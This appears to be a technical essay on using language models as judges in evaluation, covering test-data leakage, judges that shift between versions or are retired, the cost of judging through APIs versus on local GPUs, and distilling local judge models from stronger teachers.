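Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, advise researchers to presume the worst. If a provider could train on some test data, they treat the data as compromised from the first call. They recommend three precautions:

- Encrypt any test set before publishing it, and choose a licence that forbids people to distribute altered copies. A password-protected zip file is enough, and the password can be public, because the purpose is to stop automatic web crawlers and not determined cheats.
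- Refuse to send test data to a closed model unless its provider offers a way to exclude the data from training.
- Avoid questions whose solutions are already on the web. If a question comes from a web page, publish the surrounding text so that others can check whether it gives away the answer.

Only the second precaution protects a judge call, because the judge has to read the question and the reference in plain text. OpenAI's API terms now meet its condition, but they don't cover a researcher who pastes test items into an ordinary ChatGPT account while drafting the grading prompt. Balloccu and colleagues point out that papers rarely report this drafting stage. If a provider offers no exclusion, Jacovi and colleagues suggest using cheaper questions once and then discarding them. Private benchmarking systems such as TRUCE try to hide the test data from the provider altogether.

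### When the judge changes

A provider that promises not to train on submitted data can still change the judge. The same answers can then get different scores, and a developer may think a chatbot has got worse when only the judge has changed.

Toxicity researchers had this problem before language models became common judges. Many measured how offensive a model's output was with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw often updated the service without telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore a well-known set of prompts that it had first scored by 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard then about six months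 old. On one measure, the scores of 13 models changed, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

A closed judge's scores can change from one version to the next. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models on Amazon Bedrock mark 977 Portuguese essays on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the average mark changed by more than chance could explain.

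| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for marking essays between two years, its pupils' marks would drop by 133 points even if they wrote just as well. The judge's correlation with human marks would not have revealed the drop, because it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 but marked them much more harshly.

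Newer judges aren't always stricter, as the table shows, or more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax on four sets of judgments and found that no release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. An evaluator who upgraded each time would have had to recheck old scores without reliably getting a better judge.

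### Three kinds of change

The right response to a new judge depends on how it differs from the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) separates three cases, using judges that scored machine-learning research proposals.

In the simplest case, the new judge is stricter or more lenient than the old one by about the same amount throughout. A dated version of GPT-5.5 scored 48 test proposals 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than a dated version of GPT-5.4 did, and a larger set 0.73 standard deviations more strictly. An evaluator can correct most of such a shift by scoring a sample with both judges and converting one scale to the other.

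In the second case, the new judge ranks the answers differently, perhaps because it gives more weight to evidence and less to novelty. No formula can convert the old scores to new ones, because two proposals that both scored 6 under the old judge might now score 5 and 8. The evaluator has to regrade everything or keep the old judge. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones.

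In the last case, Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped telling answers apart. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different, specific explanation for each. It replaced 59% of the proposals in its predecessor's top 30%. That figure overstates the effect of the upgrade, because the older version was already erratic. The turnover was only 14 percentage points above the average from running the same version twice. Even so, a judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for ranking. Mistral-Small 3.2 did not fail in this way on a separate set of code reviews, so a judge that passes a check on one kind of work can fail on another.

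### When the judge disappears

Providers also withdraw models completely. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, came with its own judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings. The paper reports that this judge predicted people's verdicts on truthfulness with 90–96% accuracy. OpenAI later shut down the GPT-3 models the judge depended on, so *TruthFlow* (2025), which presents a method for making models more truthful, used GPT-4 with new grading prompts instead.

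The new scores are not directly comparable with older ones, because both the judge and its instructions changed. The change also affects leakage, because the new prompts give GPT-4 the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers in each grading call.

More benchmarks will soon lose their judges. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. GPT-4o grades *ExpertLongBench* and many medical evaluations. *Medmarks* replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini as one of its judges, but by February neither model will be available through the standard API.

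OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, only three months ahead. A judge fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers shuts down with the model it is based on. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted Evals tools to close on 30 November 2026. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a university group that wants to repeat a published test is unlikely to do so.

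A model's retirement can even interrupt a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 on Amazon's service after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark a second set, in English.

### Dated snapshots and downloaded weights

An evaluator can reduce the risk of the judge changing unexpectedly by requesting a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of a general model name, which may point to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 28 May 2026 the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to make its replies easier to read, so a grading program that used the model under that name would have had a different judge the next day.

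A snapshot helps only until its provider withdraws it. Users also have to trust that the model hasn't changed under the same name, because the provider controls both the weights and the software that runs them. An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can instead keep a copy indefinitely and record its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, so that anyone can check years later that they have the same model. Anyone who kept the old version of Mistral's model was unaffected by the new one. This protection applies only if evaluators control the machine that runs the model, because a company that hosts an open-weight model for others can also replace or withdraw it.

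A model with fixed weights can still give different verdicts on the same text, because models usually choose each token with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. Zhang and Yang had each downloaded model score the same proposals twice at a temperature of 0.6. For most of the models, agreement between the two runs was between 0.68 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking.

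Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but its replies can still vary between runs. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the machine processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory can also change verdicts. In Sunkavalli's tests of hosted models at temperature zero, only one of 11 judges gave exactly repeatable marks. A team that wants others to reproduce its scores should therefore record the hardware, software, precision and settings along with the weights.

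### Changing judges without losing old results

The most useful precaution is to keep every answer the judge has graded, not just the scores. If the judge changes, the team can then regrade the old answers along with the new ones, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend, so that all the scores come from one judge.

Regrading everything may cost too much, so a team can first have both judges grade a small fixed sample while the old one is still available. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, the 19-point drop between the two Opus versions, took about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 grading calls for their three-way diagnosis, on a sample that includes both good and bad work.

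If people have also graded the sample, the team can use it to correct the new judge's scores. With 100 human-marked essays for each version, Sunkavalli removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, and a single correction was usually within 13 points. The typical error on individual essays, averaged over all the judges, fell only from 191 points to 160. Correcting the average is enough to compare this year's class with last year's, but a pupil close to the pass mark could still pass under one judge and fail under the other.

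## What judging costs through an API and on one's own hardware

Regrading every old answer with a new judge means buying the same verdicts twice, so it helps to know what one round costs. Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output):

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a team wants a judge to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, each in both orders. That takes 20,000 calls, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a call costs 1.6 cents for input and 2 cents for output, so the whole job costs $720.

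Two of the strongest public models have these prices. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 on 1 December 2026, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates in late November. The table applies the formula to three jobs: the 20,000 comparisons, the same comparisons with 3,000 extra reasoning tokens per call, and grading one million live conversations in a month, with 3,000 input and 300 output tokens each.

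| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | 20,000 comparisons | Same, with reasoning | 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $720 | $3,120 | $36,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $360 | $1,560 | $18,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $180 | $780 | $9,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $68 | $293 | $3,375 |
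| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $9 | $39 | $450 |

The Gemini row will soon be out of date, because Google doubles both prices on 1 January 2027.

### Why equal prices can give different bills

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and providers charge for it as output even if the customer never sees it. In the example, 3,000 reasoning tokens per call more than quadruple the bill. The number of reasoning tokens varies greatly between judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three small, cheap models give about 3,800 verdicts on graded scales. GPT-5.6 Luna used roughly 90 reasoning tokens per verdict, Gemini 3.8 Flash 680 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 810. An estimate of 3,000 therefore suits hard material or a high reasoning setting, and a team should measure its own usage on a few dozen calls before it budgets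 for 20,000.

The reasoning setting can affect cost more than the choice of model does. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on a coding test at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort. It scored lower at maximum than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5 is half the price per token, but at its maximum setting it cost $12.82 per task and scored almost the same as Fable did at high effort. These were long coding jobs, so the dollar amounts don't carry over to judging.

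Models also split text into tokens differently. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from 4.7 onwards produce about 30% more tokens from the same text than earlier ones. Moving from Sonnet 4.6, at $3 and $15 per million input and output tokens, to Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10, therefore saves about 13% on the same text, even though the price per token is a third lower.

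### What multiplies the bill

The number of calls per item usually affects the cost more than the number of items does. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, calculates total calls by multiplying the number of benchmark questions by the calls per question and a factor for retries, and warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, and the $720 already includes this doubling.

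**Repeated votes.** A judge's scores can vary from one try to the next, so some evaluators average several. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on questions with four answers, where the judge had to score the right answer highest. GPT-5.4 did so on 71.7% of questions with one vote per answer and 81.5% with eight. Part of the gain came from having fewer ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%.

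Eight votes cost about five times as much as one, because the researchers asked for all eight replies in a single request and paid for the input once. The same saving applies to each of the 20,000 comparisons. Reading the input once costs 1.6 cents and eight replies cost 2 cents each, for a total of 17.6 cents, compared with 3.6 cents for a single vote and 28.8 cents for eight separate requests. Three votes gave most of the improvement. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight votes, at 1.2 times the price of one GPT-5.4 vote.

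Extra votes from the judge are poor value if the evaluator only wants a ranking. *GenScale* (2026) tests whether image generators draw objects at the right relative sizes. Going from one vote to five raised the judge's correlation with human judgments from 0.812 to 0.832 and multiplied the cost by five, but the ranking of the seven models tested did not change.

Some evaluators send each criterion in a rubric separately, so that the judge's verdict on one doesn't affect its verdict on the next. Ten criteria then need ten calls, but the bill grows less than tenfold because the judge writes ten verdicts either way. Suppose each verdict takes 100 tokens and the text included in every call takes 2,000. At the $8 and $40 prices, a single call for all ten criteria costs 5.6 cents, and ten calls cost 20 cents. With 41 criteria, the average for one legal task in *ExpertLongBench*, a single call costs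 18 cents and separate calls cost 82 cents. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that separate calls raised the cost far less than they raised the number of requests.

**Long transcripts.** An AI agent that works for hours leaves a record of every step, and a judge may need to read all of it. Reading 300,000 tokens with Fable 5.2 costs $2.40, so grading 1,000 records of that length costs $2,400 for input alone. Some models also cost more per token for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles that model's input price and raises its output price by half for the entire request. The same 300,000 tokens would cost $6 there. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, while Anthropic's other current models keep one rate up to a million.

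*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran each judge only once to save money. Its early trials had shown that the judge's average accuracy score differed by at most 0.6% across three runs. A team can do the same check on a small sample before paying for repeated runs.

**Judges inside training.** In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A modest run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 512,000 judge calls. If each call is the same size as those in the first example, the run's judging costs about $18,400 with Fable 5.2, $4,600 with Sonnet 5.5 or $230 with Haiku 5.5. Researchers rarely get a training run right the first time, so they may pay this several times.

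Rate limits would also slow the training run. OpenAI limits customers on its lowest paid tier to 500,000 tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra, which is enough for 200 of these calls. At that rate, the run would wait 43 hours for verdicts. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) argue in *SLMJURY* that cost becomes a bottleneck for this kind of training once an evaluation passes about 10,000 answers.

### What researchers have paid

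The published costs of benchmark judging are mostly low. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, used two judges to check long research reports from three AI systems. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) priced the grading of a company assistant that answers from retrieved documents. The last column of the table shows the costs on a common scale.

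| Study | Judge | Verdicts | Cost | Per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5,003 | $1.84 | $0.37 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,003 | $4.18 | $0.84 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,003 | $20.59 | $4.11 |
| *GenScale*, one vote | Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 1,618 | $5.22 | $3.23 |
| *GenScale*, one vote | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1,618 | $17.77 | $11 |
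| *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* | GPT-4.1 | 469 | $6.60 | $14 |
| *Autorubric* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 5,586 | $130.06 | $23 |

The *GenScale* and GPT-4.1 figures are estimates from token counts. *Autorubric*'s verdicts cost the most each, partly because its judges read long reports, and the system that wrote the longest reports cost the most to grade. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three systems in the same order, but gave all of them higher scores.

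Judging through an API can cost more than the model developer's list price. Rao and Callison-Burch reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which spread most of the requests over 11 hosting companies. They paid a third more than they would have at DeepSeek's own prices.

Ranking search results is much more expensive than grading single answers, because the judge has to compare many documents for each query. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that one such run cost $360.91, or $3.72 per query, even though the judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, at hosted prices. Using about a third of the judgments reduced the cost to $1.33 per query.

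### What lowers the bill

**Prompt caching.** *RubriX* (2026) points out that an ordinary judge reprocesses the whole rubric for every verdict, so detailed descriptions of each score make every call more expensive. If the provider caches the rubric as the shared opening of each prompt, later calls cost less. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million cached tokens instead of $8, and GPT-6.2 Astra charges $0.40. Storing the rubric costs a little more than processing it normally, but Fable charges only 1.5 cents to store 1,500 tokens for five minutes.

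If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same in every call, caching cuts the $720 to about $486. The shared text has to come first, because nothing after the first difference between prompts can be reused from the cache. Caching doesn't lower the cost of output, so it saves only 7% or 8% of the $3,120 bill, most of which pays for reasoning. It also doesn't always happen. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs with one call per criterion, Gemini reported no cached tokens, although the calls repeated the same text.

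Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve the price if the customer submits calls as a batch and waits for the results. A benchmark run can normally wait, so the $720 bill would fall to $360. Anthropic also applies its caching discount to batches, which could cut the bill to $243 if the rubric were read from the cache on every call. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight.

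**Smaller closed models.** Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost one-eightieth as much per token as the most expensive judges. No discount on a large model saves nearly as much, so a team should check whether a small model's judgments match its human labels before tuning anything else. *GenScale* and *Autorubric* both found large price gaps between usable judges.

Decision models are cheaper still. They return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so their users get no written explanation of a verdict. Jev, one such model, costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.06 to get 5,003 verdicts from Jev, compared with $1.84 to $20.59 for the same number from each of the three language models, and Jev was seldom significantly less accurate.

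**Shorter verdicts.** In the first example, the 500-token reply costs more than the 2,000-token prompt. A judge that writes only PASS or FAIL, in about ten tokens, cuts the cost from $720 to $328, but this can reduce accuracy on questions that need thought. Laddha and colleagues found that ten-token verdicts did as well as long reasoning, or better, for most small judges on mathematics with a reference answer, but often did worse on common-sense questions.

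The team with a million conversations a month may not need a verdict on each one. Grading a random 5% with Fable 5.2 costs $1,800 instead of $36,000, and the 50,000 verdicts are still enough to estimate the judge's pass rate to within half a percentage point. Sampling doesn't work if the purpose is to catch each dangerous reply before it does harm, because the other 950,000 conversations go ungraded.

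### What privacy settings cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers zero data retention for batches, so customers who require it for sensitive data can't use the batch discount. A hospital in this position pays $720 for the comparisons instead of $360. For the million monthly conversations, the difference is $18,000 a month.

Keeping the processing in one region adds another 10%. OpenAI charges this premium on models released since 5 March 2026. Anthropic charges the same on models from Claude 4.6 onwards for processing only in the United States, and regional endpoints on Amazon Bedrock also cost 10% more. This raises the hospital's bill to $792, 2.2 times what the least demanding customer pays.

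It can still use prompt caching, which reduces the regional bill to about $540. Whether it can use the background discounts is less clear, because OpenAI's background mode stores each response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can retrieve it.

Google's free tier for the Gemini API is the cheapest option, but Google uses the content sent through it to improve its products, which rules it out for secret test sets and patients' messages. Google doesn't use content from the paid tier this way.

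### How much hardware a local judge needs

A local judge has no per-token fee, but it needs a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to hold the model's weights. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights (parameters) times the bytes used to store each one. Full-quality weights normally take 16 bits, or two bytes. Storing them in 8 or 4 bits saves memory but may reduce accuracy.

| Size of judge | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
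|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 397 billion | 794 GB | 397 GB | 199 GB |

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but they still need enough memory to hold all their parameters.

The GPU also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, Llama 3.3 70B stores two sets of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 MB per token, so a call of 2,500 tokens takes 0.8 GB. An 80 GB card with the 8-bit version loaded has 10 GB left, enough for at most a dozen such calls at once. Far fewer fit when the calls contain long agent transcripts.

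*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own success, used a typical university set-up. It ran most models of up to 14 billion parameters on one 48 GB NVIDIA A40 card, 30-billion-parameter models on two, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on four. At the other extreme, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen judge in 4-bit form on eight of NVIDIA's much larger B200 cards.

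Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, put 2025 prices for the cards alone at $2,000 for a 32 GB RTX 5090 and $15,000 for an 80 GB A100. They estimated that a 32-billion-parameter model would process 200 tokens a second on the RTX 5090, and a 70-billion-parameter model 190 on the A100. At 8 bits per parameter, the 32-billion model would fill the RTX 5090, leaving no memory for the text it processes, so a real deployment would probably use 4 bits.

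By their estimate, small models pay for their hardware within about three months. The 32-billion one takes 2.3 months when the alternative is GPT-5. That figure is too optimistic for judging, for three reasons:

- It assumes that the machine works at full capacity throughout every working day. If the team has only a fifth as much to grade, each verdict costs about five times as much.
- It assumes two output tokens for every input token. A judge mostly reads, and reading is the cheaper part of an API bill, so the API alternative costs less than the model supposes.
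- It leaves out staff and maintenance, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

Correcting only the second point, with ten input tokens for each output token and a closed model priced at $2 for input and $10 for output, lengthens the payback period from 2.3 months to about six. Against a closed model at $0.10 and $0.50, the card would take decades to pay for itself, because the API would charge barely more than the electricity costs. These corrected figures still assume that a GPU processes input no faster than it generates output. In practice it processes input much faster, so the true payback periods are shorter, but not short enough to make the card worthwhile against the cheapest models.

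### The break-even volume

A more useful question for an evaluator is how many verdicts a month justify a local judge. Let F be the judge's fixed monthly cost, e its extra cost per verdict, and c the API's cost per verdict. Local judging is cheaper when F + eV is less than cV, where V is the number of verdicts a month. The break-even volume is therefore

V = F / (c − e)

On rented machines, e is close to zero, because the rent includes electricity.

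A judge that needs training also has a one-off cost. Suppose the team buys 20,000 example verdicts from Fable 5.2 at 3.6 cents each, for $720, assuming the provider's terms allow it. Renting eight GPUs for a day at $2.50 an hour each adds $480, and paying people to label 500 test answers adds perhaps $1,000. The largest expense is two weeks of an engineer's time, which comes to $8,000 at $4,000 a week. The total is $10,200, or $850 a month if the judge lasts a year.

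Most teams can no longer avoid this by training on a provider's servers. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing users pay $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so one pass through 20,000 examples of 2,500 tokens each would cost $1,250.

### A case for each side

The company with a million conversations a month might pay the amounts below to grade them all with a trained judge of about 30 billion parameters, running on two rented 80 GB GPUs. The rental and staff figures are assumptions that each team should replace with its own quotes.

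| Monthly cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | $2.50 an hour each, all month | $3,650 |
| Staff | A quarter of an engineer's time | $4,000 |
| Training | $10,200 spread over 12 months | $850 |
| **Total** | | **$8,500** |

The load looks manageable. A million conversations a month is one every 2.6 seconds. At 300 output tokens each, the judge must generate about 115 tokens a second, well within the generation speeds that Pan and colleagues assume for two cards. It must also read about 1,150 tokens a second, so the team should test the real throughput before signing a contract. Conversations can wait in a queue during busy hours.

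Whether $8,500 is cheap depends on which API judge it replaces.

| API judge replaced | Cost per verdict | Monthly API bill | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 3.6 cents | $36,000 | 236,000 |
| Fable 5.2, batch | 1.8 cents | $18,000 | 472,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9 cents | $9,000 | 944,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5, batch | 0.45 cents | $4,500 | 1.9 million |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.045 cents | $450 | 18.9 million |

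If the company needs a judge as good as Fable 5.2, and the local judge matches it on the company's conversations, running the judge locally saves $27,500 a month. If Sonnet 5.5 is good enough, the two options cost almost the same, and a price cut or batch discount would make the API cheaper. If Haiku 5.5 is good enough, cost is no reason to run a judge locally. The 18.9 million verdicts in the last row would also need more machines, which would raise the break-even volume further.

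Buying the cards narrows the gap a little. Two A100s at the 2025 price, spread over three years, cost about $920 a month including electricity, compared with $3,650 a month to rent. The company would also need a server to put them in, and it would still own the cards if it stopped grading after six months.

The API is clearly the better choice for the university group that grades 5,000 answers twice a year. Its 10,000 calls, at 2,000 input and 500 output tokens each, cost $360 a year with Fable 5.2 or $90 with Sonnet 5.5. A $2,000 card spread over three years costs $667 a year and, at 200 tokens a second, would be generating verdicts for only about seven hours a year. Renting a card for ten hours per round costs only $50 a year, but one day of the engineer's time, at the rate above, costs $800, more than two years of grading with Fable.

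That changes if the group already has a GPU cluster and someone who runs models on it, because an untrained local judge then adds almost no cost. It also changes if the data must stay on site. The API price is then irrelevant, and the group only needs to find the cheapest machine that can run an adequate judge.

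## How a local judge is trained on a stronger model's verdicts

A model small enough to run on one or two graphics cards is often a poor judge until someone trains it to grade. In an extreme example from *JudgeLM* (2023), the open-weight model Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of 5,000 comparisons. After training on GPT-4's verdicts, it produced scores every time and agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of the comparisons.

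Researchers call this kind of training distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, grades many answers, and an open-weight model, the student, learns to reproduce what the teacher wrote. The finished judge runs on the evaluator's own machines and no longer needs the teacher.

### From prompts to a finished judge

If the hospital with the chatbot for discharged patients wants its own judge for advice about medicines, it first needs prompts and, for each prompt, answers of mixed quality, because a judge trained only on good answers can't learn what a bad one looks like. The simplest way to get this mixture is to have several models answer the same prompts. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and collected answers from five small open models.

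The teacher then grades every answer against the rubric and explains each verdict. Some replies will be unusable because they contain no readable verdict or because the verdict depends on the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each pair in both orders and dropped every pair whose verdict changed, leaving 300,000 examples. This filter keeps some of the teacher's position bias out of the student. It probably also removes many of the closest calls, which a judge most needs to practise.

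If the teacher's provider allows it (many restrict training on their models' outputs), the hospital next fine-tunes an open-weight model on the remaining examples. Finally, it tests the new judge on staff-graded answers that were not used in training. Agreement with the teacher is not a sufficient test, because a judge that copied all the teacher's verdicts, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

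### One training example and its loss

The example below is invented, but its format is the one that Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, used.

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | I take warfarin and my knee hurts. Is ibuprofen all right? | No |
| Answer to grade | Yes, as long as you take it with food. | No |
| Reference answer, worth 5 | Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist whether paracetamol would suit you. | No |
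| Rubric | Does the answer warn about dangerous combinations of medicines? 1: it recommends one. 3: it gives a vague warning. 5: it names the danger and gives a safe next step. (Scores 2 and 4 have descriptions too.) | No |
| Teacher's explanation | The answer approves ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. Food does not remove the risk of bleeding, and the answer never mentions that risk. | Yes |
| Teacher's score | 1 | Yes |

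Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one example, it is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the grading prompt (the first four rows), and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's reply. At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's reply up to that point, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote the score "1" and the student gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

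The loss excludes the prompt because the student is being trained to grade, not to write patients' questions. Kim and colleagues found that including it made the judge worse.

The score is a single token at the end of perhaps 40, so most of the loss measures how well the student imitates the wording of the explanation. The loss also ignores the order of the scores. If the teacher gave a 1, the penalty is the same whether the student leans towards 2 or equally strongly towards 5.

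Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, deal with the first problem by removing the explanation from some of their examples, so those examples teach only the verdict. They also point out a more general weakness of copying a teacher. In training, the student always continues the teacher's text, but when grading it must continue its own, which may differ from anything in its training data.

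### Whether the explanations help

Explanations make the training data more expensive, since the teacher model's provider charges for every token. Evidence suggests that they improve the student model, but it is weaker than it first appears.

PandaLM's 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 59.3% of test pairs. A version trained on verdicts without explanations or reference answers reached only 47.3%. But people preferred the second answer in 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a program that always picked the second answer would have scored about the same. The version trained only on verdicts seems to have barely learned to compare answers, and better training settings might have helped it.

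Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on Prometheus. On answers like those in its training data, leaving out the explanations lowered the smaller model's correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.86 to 0.67. On an outside set of questions, the correlation fell only from 0.46 to 0.41.

### Four early judges

Most later work builds on four systems from 2023 and 2024. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) describes the last of them. The table shows results for the largest version of each judge.

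| Judge | Base model and parameters | Teacher | Training examples | Main result | GPT-4 on the same human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA, 7 and 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 comparisons | 67% agreement with people | 66% |
| *JudgeLM* | Vicuna, 7, 13 and 33 billion | GPT-4 | 100,000 comparisons | 89% agreement with GPT-4, 75% with people | 66% |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat, 7 and 13 billion | GPT-4 | 100,000 scored answers | 0.90 correlation with people | 0.88 |
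| Prometheus 2 | Mistral, 7 billion, and Mixtral, 47 billion | GPT-4 | 100,000 scored answers and 200,000 comparisons | 0.56 correlation with people, 72% agreement on pairs | 0.68 and 80% |

The four judges were not all given the same test, so the table doesn't rank them. PandaLM and JudgeLM were both tested against the same set of human-labelled pairs. That set is fairly easy because Wang and colleagues removed the pairs on which their annotators disagreed, which cut it from 2,500 pairs to about 1,000.

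PandaLM came first and was built partly for privacy. Wang and colleagues wanted to choose the best training settings for five models without sending the outputs to an API, where they might leak. They searched 80 combinations of settings for each model, and the 7-billion-parameter judge made all 800 comparisons between versions locally. Human experts then compared the chosen versions with versions trained on the usual settings. Over 170 instructions, the chosen versions won about 80 times on average and lost 25.

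A judge that is right about only 59% of individual pairs of answers can still pick the better of two models, because many of its errors cancel out over many answers. It would be a bad choice for deciding whether a particular patient got dangerous advice.

### Training away a judge's biases

*JudgeLM* countered position bias through the training data instead of by asking the judge twice. It added copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped, along with the teacher's scores for them, so that the student couldn't do well by favouring a position. In a small trial with 3,500 examples, this raised the share of verdicts unaffected by answer order from 73% to 79%.

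Reference answers also caused a problem for a student trained without them. In *JudgeLM*, such a student agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of comparisons when it judged without references, but on 73.1% when it was given one for each question. The references should have made the task easier, but agreement fell because the prompts no longer looked like those in its training. *JudgeLM* fixed this by training with references and removing them from a random part of the examples. The resulting judge agreed with GPT-4 on 76.9% of comparisons without references and 80.4% with them.

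The size of the base model mattered more than the amount of data. A 33-billion-parameter student trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often (85.4%) than a 7-billion-parameter one trained on 100,000 (83.7%). The 100,000 verdicts cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each, so 3,500 would have cost about $140. A team with enough memory for a larger model should try a few thousand examples before it buys 100,000.

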